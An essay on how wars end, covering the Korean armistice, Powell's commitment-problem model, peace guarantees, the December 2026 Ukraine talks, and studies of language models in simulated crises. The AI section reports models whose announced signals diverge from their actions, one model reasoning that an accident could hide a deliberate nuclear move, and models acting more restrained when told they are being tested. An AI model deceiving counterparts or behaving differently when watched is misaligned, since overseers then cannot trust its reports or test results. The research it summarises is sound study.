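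Both sides had agreed to keep fighting during the talks, since neither trusted the other to stop. Min analysed the full transcripts and daily military reports by computer to test how the fighting affected more than 700 meetings. Both delegations discussed the issues more seriously when recent fighting had favoured either side, and made more accusations and propaganda speeches when it had been indecisive. The talks did not move steadily towards agreement, and in February 1952 the Communists set them back by nominating the Soviet Union as a neutral supervisor of the armistice.

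The dispute over prisoners caused the longest delay. The Communists demanded the return of every prisoner and cited the Geneva Convention of 1949, which requires captors to send prisoners home once hostilities end. The UN side wanted to return only those willing to go. Some had fought for the Chinese Nationalists before the Communists forced them into their army, and others were South Koreans whom North Korea had conscripted. In a recent precedent, the Western Allies had sent Soviet prisoners home after the Second World War, and Stalin had many of them imprisoned or killed. Gideon Rose, the editor of Foreign Affairs, discusses this history in BackStory's *Mission Accomplished*, which also mentions that the Chinese negotiators brought no winter clothes because everyone expected a quick agreement.

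In April 1952 the UN side made what it called a final offer, and on 8 October it suspended the talks. They resumed in April 1953, after Stalin's death, and the Communists accepted the UN terms on prisoners on 4 June. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, who opposed any deal that left Korea divided, then released about 25,000 anti-Communist prisoners from the camps. The two sides signed the armistice on 27 July.

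The United Nations side alone suffered more than 125,000 casualties, including the wounded, during the prisoner dispute, which lasted about fifteen months. Half of China's casualties in the war came after talks began. According to *The Hijacked War*, 14,220 Chinese and 7,574 North Korean prisoners finally refused to go home. Including those Rhee released, about 47,000 prisoners avoided forced return, so the UN side suffered between two and three casualties for each of them.

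That comparison probably overstates the harm the principle caused. Stalin had urged the Communist delegates to take a hard line throughout, because a long war would drain the United States and strain its alliances, so he might have found another reason to delay. The UN side was in no hurry either. In late 1951 two senior American officials concluded that the war was going well enough to make a quick agreement unnecessary, but that talks should continue to satisfy America's allies.

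The UN position is easiest to defend for prisoners who faced death or long imprisonment at home, and for South Koreans who had never chosen to fight for the North. It less clearly justified fighting on without looking for another way to protect them. In December 1952 the UN General Assembly backed an Indian plan to put the prisoners under a commission of neutral countries. China and the Soviet Union rejected it, but the armistice they accepted seven months later used much the same arrangement.

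## Making a settlement hold when neither side trusts the other

The Korean armistice has held since 1953, although the two Korean governments do not trust each other and have never signed a peace treaty. A demilitarised zone four kilometres wide separates their armies, and American troops have stayed in the South under a defence treaty that the United States and South Korea signed in October 1953. Many wars continue partly because nobody has offered the combatants similar safeguards. Both sides may prefer a deal to more fighting, but one refuses it because it expects the enemy to rearm during the truce and then demand more.

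### The commitment problem

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that commitment problems like this one explain some wars better than private information does. Like Weisiger, Powell doubts that learning about the enemy can take as long as many wars last. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Britain's path to war in 1939 poses a different problem for explanations based on private information, because the British government became more willing to fight as it learned that Hitler wanted things it would not concede.

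Powell sets aside private information and assumes that both sides know everything relevant. They are dividing an income that arrives every year, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can fight to secure a share for good, though fighting destroys part of the income, and the balance of power between them is shifting. Suppose side B is getting stronger. Let V be the total value of the income, M<sub>A</sub> and M<sub>B</sub> what each side could secure by fighting now, M<sub>B</sub>′ what B could secure by fighting next year, and δ the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit due in a year. Powell's condition for war is then

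δM<sub>B</sub>′ − M<sub>B</sub> > V − (M<sub>A</sub> + M<sub>B</sub>)

The left side is how much B's position will improve if B waits, and the right side is what A and B would together save by not fighting. If the improvement is larger than the saving, B cannot credibly offer A enough to keep the peace.

Suppose A and B are fighting over a province that yields 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, its whole stream of income is worth 10. A war would settle for good who owns the province and would cost each side 1. A would win with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.4 after a year's truce, because B would use the year to rearm.

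1. Fighting now is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to A and 3 − 1 = 2 to B. War wastes 2, and the bargaining range runs from 6 to 8.
2. In a year, B could win with probability 0.6, and war would be worth 6 − 1 = 5 to it. B will not settle for less than that, so A can count on at most 5 from then on.
3. The most that B can credibly offer A for waiting is all of this year's income, plus 5 in a year's time. That is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.
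4. A can get 6 by fighting, so it fights.

B would willingly promise A 0.7 a year forever, which would be worth 7 to A and leave B with 3 instead of 2. B may intend to keep the promise today, but in a year it will be able to get 5 by threatening war, and A knows this. Powell's condition gives the same result, since 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, which is more than the 2 that peace would save.

The two sides need a way to make the truce less dangerous to A. Better intelligence would not help, because neither side has misjudged anything. If A's chance of winning after the truce were q, peace would be worth up to 1.9 + 9q to A, which reaches 6 when q is about 0.46. A guarantee that kept A's chance above that level would make peace possible, even if it left A a good deal weaker than it is now.

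The more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift in power needed to cause it. In Powell's version of the model, when the two sides care almost as much about the future as the present, a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize breaks out only if the shift is more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half the prize, no shift is large enough to cause it.

Researchers can't easily test this on real wars, because they can't give one country a rearming enemy and not another. Kai Quek tested it in the laboratory in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017). Participants bargained over a prize and could fight for it at a cost, and conflict was more common when a coming shift in power created a commitment problem. This is evidence that a commitment problem can cause fighting by itself. The experiment can't show how many wars commitment problems cause, since participants risking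 small sums may take chances that a government would not.

### Total victory as a substitute for trust

A can also solve the problem by removing B's ability to fight again. Dan Reiter's 2009 book *How Wars End* argues that this is why some governments pursue absolute victory when they could have limited terms, and why some that are losing refuse to offer concessions. It examines more than twenty decisions in wars from the American Civil War to Korea. In May 1940, Britain's War Cabinet discussed asking Italy to help find out Germany's terms. Churchill argued against it, partly because he expected Germany to demand disarmament, which would leave Britain at Hitler's mercy. Defeat in France made Britain's prospects much worse but did not change that argument.

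A side that distrusts its enemy may still settle if finishing the war would bring losses that are too heavy. If A in the example stood to lose 2 instead of 1 by finishing the war, fighting would be worth only 5, and A would accept a peace worth 5.5 without trusting B any more than before. The American government made a similar choice in Korea. In the autumn of 1950 it tried to destroy the North Korean state, which would otherwise have been free to attack again, but after China intervened it returned to defending the South.

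Some evidence suggests that victory can lead to a longer peace. In a 2008 article, Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Reiter found that peace between states lasted longer after wars in which one side imposed a new government on the other. This may be partly because the losers had been thoroughly beaten, since a victor must usually win decisively before it can choose the enemy's government. The finding also doesn't account for the lives lost in winning, and a war to change a government can kill far more people than a limited settlement followed by some risk of another war.

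### Why peace may come only near exhaustion

Many civil wars end in settlements despite commitment problems, a difficulty Fearon raised that also applies to wars between states. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, count 67 of 104 interstate wars from 1816 to 1991 as ending short of total victory. They therefore ask how fighting itself might solve the commitment problem.

In one model, two sides bargain before each battle and can attack each other even after reaching an agreement. An attack on an enemy who has stopped fighting is more likely to succeed than an ordinary battle. The threat of a long war could deter such an attack, but neither side can make that threat credibly because both want to settle as soon as they can. The attacker therefore risks little.

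An invented war between two equal sides, fought under their model's rules, shows how this works. Each side starts with resources of 70, and they are fighting over a prize worth 60, so there is 200 to divide. Each side loses 10 in every battle. If both fight, each has a 15% chance of collapsing and losing everything to the other. If one attacks by surprise, the victim has a 30% chance of collapsing and the attacker has none.

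| Battles already fought | Total left | Each side's half | Value of a surprise attack | Can peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 101.7 | No |
| 1 | 180 | 90 | 92.1 | No |
| 2 | 160 | 80 | 84 | No |
| 3 | 140 | 70 | 78 | No |
| 4 | 120 | 60 | 58 | Yes |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 52 | No |
| 6 | 80 | 40 | 39 | Yes |

After three battles, a surprise attack has a 30% chance of taking the 120 that would be left. If it fails, the attacker loses only 10, because the two sides then settle for 60 each instead of 70. The attack is worth 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 60 = 78, which is more than the 70 from peace. After four battles, a failed attack would leave 100, and peace cannot hold at that level, so at least one more battle would follow. This is just enough to deter both sides from attacking.

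The two sides can first settle after the fourth battle, when together they have spent 80 fighting over a prize worth 60. Each ends up with 60, less than it had before the war, and the chance that both would last that long was only 24%. If they don't settle then, their next opportunity comes after the sixth battle, when each has enough left to fight just one more. Leventoğlu and Slantchev show that if the prize is large enough, the two sides never settle and fight until one collapses.

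This result fits wars that end when both armies are worn out, though exhaustion could end a war for simpler reasons. The result also depends heavily on how much a surprise attack can achieve, so two armies may be able to stop much earlier if they are in deep fortifications or if outsiders are watching them.

### What each device changes

In the example of the rearming enemy, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (10q + c) to A, where q is A's chance of winning after the truce and c is the loss B would suffer by going back to war. With q at 0.4 and c at 1, this comes to 5.5. Negotiators can therefore help by keeping A stronger, increasing B's losses from a new war, or slowing the shift in power. The effect sizes in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the devices work.

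| Device | What it changes in the example | Most that peace can give A | Enough to beat 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.50 | No |
| Buffer zone | A's later chance is 0.43 | 5.77 | No |
| Inspection | B's rearmament has an 80% chance of discovery halfway through | 6.20 | Yes |
| Staged withdrawal | A's chance takes three years to fall to 0.4 | 6.36 | Yes |
| Outside troops | There is a one-in-five chance that they restore A's chance to 0.7 | 6.04 | Yes |
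| Automatic sanctions | A new war costs B 1.6 | 6.04 | Yes |
| Power-sharing | A's later chance is 0.5 | 6.40 | Yes |

A buffer zone gives the defender some warning, because an attacking army has to cross several kilometres of empty ground. It seldom stops a determined attacker, so its effect in the table is small. It helps more where the main danger is a surprise attack. Suppose that, in the war of equal sides, a zone with observers cut a surprise attacker's chance of winning at once from 30% to 20% and gave the attacker a 10% chance of collapsing. An attack before the first battle would then be worth 99 to the attacker, less than the 100 each side could have without fighting.

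**Inspection.** Inspectors help if A can act on what they find. Suppose the settlement gives A 6.2 and B 3.8 and forbids B to rearm. If inspectors discover a violation after six months, when A's chance of winning has fallen only to 0.55, A can go back to war, which would be worth 3.5 to B. If B escapes discovery, it ends up with about 5. B will therefore keep to the terms if the inspectors are at least about 80% likely to catch it, provided A is willing to attack when they do. A has reason to, since attacking would be worth 4.5 to it, while waiting would let B later push it down to about 3. From 2014 to 2022, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe recorded hundreds of thousands of ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine, but the parties had agreed on no penalty for them.

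If A's advantage comes from land that the settlement requires it to hand back, A can withdraw in stages. In the example, A collects the province's whole income for three years while its chance of winning falls by a tenth each year, and after that it gets half. Two years would not quite be enough, since peace would then be worth 5.95 to A. Israel returned the Sinai to Egypt in stages over three years, ending in April 1982, and could check at each stage whether Egypt was keeping its side of the treaty. The risk is greatest at the last stage, after which the withdrawing side has nothing left to hold back.

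**Outside troops.** A guarantor's force can deter an attack even if it is too small to win a war, because killing its soldiers would make it harder for the guarantor's government to stay out. In the example, a one-in-five chance of effective help is enough. B's estimate of that chance is the one that matters, because it determines what B would demand, but A must also know that B takes the guarantor seriously. Troops can also leave. In May 1967 the United Nations force in the Sinai left when Egypt told it to, and war began less than three weeks later.

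**Automatic sanctions.** Sanctions add to what B would lose by breaking the deal and starting a new war. They need to add about 0.56, and B will discount any threat it thinks the other side may not carry out. If sanctions would take 1 from B but have only an even chance of returning, they add 0.5, which is too little. One way to make sanctions more certain is to have them return by default if nobody can agree. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint from one of the other parties would bring back United Nations sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, and it brought the sanctions back but did not save the deal.

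**Power-sharing.** After a civil war, the two sides usually have to live under one government with one army. If A is a rebel group that must disband, its later chance of winning might fall to 0.1, and peace would be worth at most 2.8 to it. If its officers instead keep commands in a joint army, its chance might fall only to 0.5. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied 38 negotiated endings to civil wars and found that peace was more likely to last when the sides shared power in more ways, such as through the army, the economy and regional government. The sides also have to carry out what they agreed. Angola held elections in 1992 before the government and the rebel movement UNITA had finished merging their armies. UNITA's leader rejected the results and used the forces he still had to return to war.

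Some of these devices are expensive to maintain. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which deterring an attack indefinitely costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. If A could keep its later chance at 0.5 only by spending an extra 0.05 a year on its own army, the spending would cost it 0.5 in total. Peace would then be worth 5.9 to A, so A would fight.

### Whether guarantees and strong terms make peace last

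Barbara Walter's 1997 article *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* reports that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter argues that civil wars are harder to settle because a settlement requires at least one side to disarm just when it most needs protection. She found that when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, negotiations succeeded whatever the sides had been fighting about. Without such a guarantee, they usually failed.

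The number of negotiated cases was small, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee deals that look likely to work. Virginia Page Fortna's later research on peacekeeping makes the second worry less serious. She found that peacekeepers tend to go to the more difficult civil wars, and that peace still lasts longer where they go.

Fortna also studied which terms help peace last after wars between states. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), she compared ceasefires from the half-century after the Second World War, accounting for how decisive and deadly each war had been and how strong each side was. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees by outsiders, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all seemed to help.

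Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen challenged this two years later in *Making and Keeping Peace*. They argued that a ceasefire lasts as long as its terms match what each side thinks it could get by fighting. If outsiders press the combatants to stop before the fighting has shown who is stronger, one of them will soon think it can do better by fighting on. In their analysis, ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if they came about under such pressure or followed wars with inconsistent battlefield results. Strong terms no longer made a reliable difference.

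These findings conflict less than they seem to, because pressing the sides to sign is different from enforcing the terms afterwards. Suppose a great power threatens A with a penalty of 1 if it refuses a truce today. The penalty lowers the value of fighting from 6 to 5, so A accepts a peace worth 5.5. If the great power loses interest after a month, A's chance of winning has hardly changed, and A will probably go back to war. A guarantor that stays could prevent this by raising A's chance of winning later. Werner and Yuen's result is therefore a warning to mediators who want a quick signature, but it is much weaker evidence against a guarantor willing to remain for decades.

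Over many years the balance of power will change for reasons nobody foresaw, and a treaty whose terms cannot change with it gives the stronger side a reason to break it. Joint commissions may help partly because they let the sides make small adjustments without reopening the whole settlement.

### The Ukraine talks in December 2026

Ukraine and Russia each say that the other would use a pause to prepare for another war. President Zelensky wants decades of protection against a new Russian attack. On 5 December the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, accused European governments of dragging out negotiations while they build up their forces through 2029, according to Xinhua's *Multilateral Ukraine talks with Europeans may prove futile* (2026). A month earlier, he had said that security guarantees must be mutual, RIA Novosti reported.

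Governments have publicly agreed on very little. On 4 December, Ukraine, five European countries, the European Union and NATO called guarantees "essential to a comprehensive settlement" and asked Russia to name a date for talks (Prime Minister's Office, *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation*, 2026). The United States took part in the meeting. According to The Insider's *Евросоюз, страны Е5, НАТО и Украина опубликовали совместное заявление*, the first published version of the statement listed the United States as a signatory, but a later version did not.

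The American envoy Jared Kushner has said that President Trump is willing to consider giving Ukraine a guarantee like NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. In a post quoted in Antena 3's *Jared Kushner anunță că Trump e dispus să ofere Ucrainei garanții*, he added that Trump would have to approve it, subject to "constitutional and congressional processes". Trump would do so only if the wider security arrangements made it highly unlikely that Ukraine would ever invoke the guarantee. Kushner also told reporters he thought the Russians were now comfortable with such a guarantee, according to the Hindustan Times.

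Russian officials have been much less accommodating in public. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov rejected even "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine. ABC News' *Russia dusts off its prewar demands* (2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin has warned that Russia will not accept European troops in Ukraine after the war and would treat them as a legitimate target. Moscow has also revived its demands of December 2021, which included keeping NATO troops out of anywhere they were not stationed in 1997.

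The more detailed accounts of what the negotiators are discussing come from people who did not give their names:

- US negotiators have privately ruled out sending troops to Ukraine or setting up bases there, people familiar with the talks said in Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026).
- Putin has privately accepted an Article 5-like guarantee, provided that NATO puts no troops or bases in Ukraine. This comes from one source of the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, whose account appears in UA.News' *Putin agreed to security guarantees for Ukraine based on the NATO model* (2026).
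- According to the same source, the United States proposed that Russian troops pull back from the border once the sides sign a ceasefire, and that NATO forces deploy to Ukraine immediately if Russia attacks again.
- Sanctions on Russia would return automatically. Ignatius's source says that massing troops for an invasion would trigger them, while a US official quoted by the Hindustan Times says they would return within 24 hours of a violation.
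- The European Union is drafting its own rules for lifting sanctions gradually and reimposing them at once, but has not agreed on a plan with Washington, four officials told Politico, according to Європейська правда's *Politico* (2026).

If these accounts are right, negotiators are trying to build a guarantee without the outside troops that would normally make it believable. Article 5 lets each ally decide what help to give, so copying its wording would not add much by itself. Attacking a NATO member is so risky partly because of the alliance's joint planning, its command structure and the allied soldiers already stationed near Russia. Ukraine received weaker promises in 1994, when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but not to defend it.

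Ukraine's ambassador to NATO, Alyona Hetmanchuk, has asked for a binding treaty with set procedures for responding to an attack, joint military plans, regular exercises, and equipment and units stationed in Ukraine in advance, according to h.ua. Equipment alone might partly substitute for troops, because soldiers could reach it faster than they could bring their own. But it would not put any of the guarantor's people at risk on the first day of an attack, so the guarantor's government could still decide not to send troops.

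Six NATO diplomats also worry that if Russia attacked Ukraine again and the response was weak, other countries might doubt Article 5 as well (*NATO allies conflicted over U.S. proposal on Ukraine security guarantees*, The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). This could make allies more reluctant to give a vague guarantee, but it would also give them a stronger reason to honour one they had given.

The sanctions plan has a similar weakness. In September 2026 Trump signed a law providing for new sanctions on Russia and tariffs of up to 500% on its goods. He then waived the new measures two days before they were due to take effect, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Trump Administration Waives Graham Act Sanctions And Tariffs Targeting Russia* (2026). The waiver may have been sensible during negotiations, but it gives Moscow a reason to doubt that penalties written into American law will take effect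 on time. In the European Union, all 27 governments normally have to agree to impose sanctions, so any one government could block their return. The plan would be more credible if the sanctions came back by default and governments had to agree to stop them. If massing troops were enough to trigger the sanctions, they would arrive while they could still prevent an attack, but governments would have to agree on whether an exercise near the border was preparation for war.

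Russia may be refusing Western troops because it believes that NATO forces in Ukraine would threaten it, in which case it has a commitment problem of its own, or because it wants to keep the option of attacking again. Its public statements can't settle which, since it would say the same things either way. Its response to the reported pullback would be better evidence. If Russia mainly fears attack, it should be willing to keep its troops away from the border and allow inspections, as long as Ukraine and its allies accept similar limits. It would lose much more by agreeing if it were planning another invasion.

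In principle, a settlement could hold without Western troops. In the example, a buffer zone that keeps A's later chance at 0.43 reduces the extra loss that sanctions must impose on B from about 0.56 to about 0.26. But every part of such a package depends on what the American and European governments would do years from now, under leaders who have not yet taken office. Ukraine therefore has good reason to insist on written terms before it gives up anything it could not recover, including any territory.

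## How AI systems behave when they must decide whether to stop

Leaders deciding whether to fight on increasingly get forecasts and options from AI. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists eight American military programmes from May 2024 to July 2025 that use, or probably use, language models, which are AI systems trained to predict and produce text. Some summarise intelligence or help with targeting. Thunderforge, a planning system, is meant to draft operational plans and orders and test them in automated wargames, under human oversight.

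Some weapons also carry out part of an attack on their own. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target an operator has picked, even after jamming cuts the radio link.

No government has said that it lets an AI decide whether to end a war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Those statements don't cover the advice an AI gives. If a planning system offers a president three offensives and no settlement, the president still makes the decision but may never consider the option that would have ended the war.

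### Weapons that must recognise a surrender or obey a ceasefire

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking people who clearly show that they intend to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A human soldier can usually recognize that intent. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Kuwait's Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an unarmed American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship's guns, and the people watching its video understood that the soldiers were surrendering.

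A weapon that selects its own targets would have to recognize surrender without human help. Soldiers surrender by raising their hands, dropping their rifles or waving something white, and a badly wounded soldier may be unable to do any of these. The philosopher Robert Sparrow examined the problem in 2015. Armies could agree on one signal that every such weapon obeys, such as a radio beacon, but soldiers could then use it to protect themselves while they kept fighting. The problem is smaller for a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles, since it does not target people.

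Mistakes would also make wars harder to end, because soldiers who expect a machine to kill them even if they surrender have little reason to stop fighting.

For a ceasefire to work, the order to stop must also reach the weapon. Autonomy is most useful where jamming blocks radio signals, and the jamming may block that order too. Sea mines posed a similar problem, and a Hague convention of 1907 required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. The same approach would work for a drone that can fly for only 30 minutes, since its commander can stop launching half an hour before the ceasefire begins. The approach is harder to apply to a weapon that lies in wait for months. Its designers could make it switch off unless it regularly receives a new order, but then the enemy could disable it by jamming.

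The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required the weapons to finish an attack within the time and area their commander intended, or else to stop or get an operator's input. Even so, some weapon will eventually strike after a ceasefire has begun, and the side it hits will not know whether the attack was deliberate. Combatants could reduce this danger by telling each other beforehand which weapons might still be active, where, and for how long.

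### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Deciding to stop is a broader task than recognising that an enemy has stopped. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested this decision by having three language models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

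On every turn, each model went through the same steps:

1. It assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls the signal, and privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each a number, with 0 for returning to the start line, 450 for limited nuclear use and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

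No model chose any of the eight options with negative numbers. The mildest of these was a symbolic gesture of restraint, and another was to cease military activities and propose a ceasefire. The most accommodating option the models chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times (6.9% of their actions). When they de-escalated, they used less force without conceding anything.

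Threats seldom made an opponent back down either. The other side de-escalated only 25% of the time after an action at the nuclear level, a category that includes threats and demonstrations.

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

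| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then, just before the deadline, chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

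That game ended in all-out nuclear war because Payne had built in accidents. Each action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of turning into a more severe one, and only the side that had acted knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice. Payne attributes both to accidents in the main text but describes them as choices in some of the footnotes. Gemini chose all-out war once.

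The accidents resemble a stray attack after a ceasefire, and the models did not always try to clear them up. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident might cover for a deliberate nuclear move, because the opponent would see both as part of one plan.

The gap between signals and actions would also be a problem in peace talks, because an enemy that had watched Claude or Gemini fight would have good reason to doubt a promise to stop. Claude did roughly what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions, but went further than announced in 70% of its actions between 200 and 500. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

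### Why the rules discouraged concessions

Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they believe any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules of the game are a simpler explanation for much of what happened.

Payne's game could end through a decisive gain in territory, a surrender, all-out nuclear war by both sides or the turn limit, but not by agreement. The side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory, so a model that proposed a ceasefire would have lost ground to any opponent that kept fighting. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so there was no bargaining range, meaning no settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting on. Real wars usually have such a range because fighting destroys things that both sides value. Fighting in the game wore down both armies, but neither side could win by preserving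 its own.

The deadline effect may have a similar cause. A side that was behind on the last turn was certain to lose, and a narrow defeat counted the same as a catastrophic one. Such a player has the same reason to gamble as a leader who will lose office whether he settles or suffers a rout. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a related result about how wars start. Of its baseline games, 65% ended in conflict, and war was more likely when the models knew that the game would last a fixed number of periods.

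Payne also told the models what backing down would mean. One scenario included a warning to a declining power that backing down "triggers a cascade of challenges globally". Playing that role, Claude was at least partly repeating its instructions when it explained an escalation by writing that accepting the enemy's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally". In another scenario, Payne told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

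Payne replies to this kind of objection that the same instructions produced very different behaviour. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the alliance scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory, while Claude and Gemini escalated quickly in the same scenario. This shows that the models differ in how readily they escalate, but it is less help in explaining why none of them conceded.

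The sample is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, there would have been about a 3% chance of all six coming in the eight games with deadlines. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not have been the cause. Payne had no human players for comparison, and people playing to win under these rules might not have conceded either. Newer models have replaced all three models.

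The study establishes that a model given a role, a rival and a contest to win may not look for a way to end it on its own. A government that used such a model as an adviser would have to ask explicitly for settlement options.

### A game in which models can make peace

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models can negotiate an end to fighting. Fifteen models played 54 one-on-one matches on a small map, each trying to destroy its opponent's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. Neither player could see the whole map or how much uranium the other had. They could send messages, issue an ultimatum, propose a three-turn ceasefire, or agree to peace, which ended the match in a draw.

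The models made many offers and accepted very few. Only one of the 54 matches ended in an agreed peace.

Again, the scoring explains much of this behavior. A win was worth 3 points, peace 1 point to each side, and a defeat or mutual destruction nothing. A player with an even chance of winning could expect 1.5 points from fighting on, so it should refuse peace. Peace is the better choice only for a player whose chance of winning is below one third. That can be true of both players only if the chance of mutual destruction is above one third, so in most matches peace would not have been good for both sides. The instructions also presented peace only as a way to force a draw.

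A side that accepted an ultimatum got half a point, which made surrender worthwhile if its chance of winning was below one sixth. Ricci records sides accepting ultimatums, so models sometimes surrender when the rules reward it.

The ceasefires also stopped attacks for three turns but let both sides keep collecting uranium for a bomb, so a player that feared its enemy was closer to building one had a reason to refuse. This is a small version of the commitment problem. If peace were worth 2 points to each side, Ricci's game could separate these explanations from a general reluctance to settle. Two evenly matched players would then both do better by agreeing, so a model that still refused would be making a mistake.

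### How much the wording of a question changes the answer

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, published in August 2026, tests models without putting them in a contest. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models recommended what a named country should do. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

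The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23% of their answers on escalation, depending on the model, and nuclear use itself in less than 2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation 58% of the time.

GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's, where it reached at least the level of limited nuclear use in 64% of its games. Part of the difference arises because Payne's figure counts whole games instead of single answers. Those games lasted 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games. Reaching 64% would require a chance of about 6% per turn. Payne's figure also includes some threats of larger strikes, which widens the gap. The rest of the difference probably comes from the model having an opponent, a history and a game it could lose.

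The models' answers to the benchmark often changed from run to run. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks such a system once and acts on the answer may therefore be following a recommendation that came up by chance. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

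The benchmark had no option to negotiate terms, so it did not test whether models would settle. A small check suggests that models that never concede when choosing from a list may still propose a deal when they can write their own answer. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models rejected every listed option in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

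Users can also make models more restrained. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day wargame in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. The researchers scored each action from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
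| Short summary of research on escalation | Not stated | 8% |
| Instruction to think about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Least random setting | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last instruction, the model took no nuclear actions, though it still escalated somewhat. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Ten runs per change, with one small model, give that conclusion little support. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to an aggressor would have scored as well as one that reached a fair settlement. Every game began in peace, so the games tested staying out of a war more than ending one.

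A model's behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use if one added sentence can make it more restrained. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, as leaders of a country, how willing they were to start a war. Their average willingness was 20.7 out of 100. When Chupilkin added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 became less willing.

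The models' reasons changed too. The chance of success mattered most to 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, but civilian casualties mattered most to 12 once it was included, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and to public support at home. Chupilkin tested only the decision to start a war, but similar shifts are likely in decisions about whether to continue one, since success and public support matter there too.

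A long war may also change a model's judgments. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models. A measure of the civilian harm they accepted in their strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The rise may only reflect harder choices in the later turns. Still, a model judging whether continuing is proportionate should not accept more civilian deaths merely because the war has gone on for some time.

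### Whether models cling to failing choices

People may commit more to a failing course of action because they chose it. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted Staw's business experiment to test whether a language model does the same. They ran 6,500 trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to divide money between two divisions of a company.

| The model's position | What it did after its division had done badly |
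|---|---|
| Alone, having made the first investment | Gave the failing division 23% of the new money |
| Alone, after someone else's first investment | Gave it 26% |
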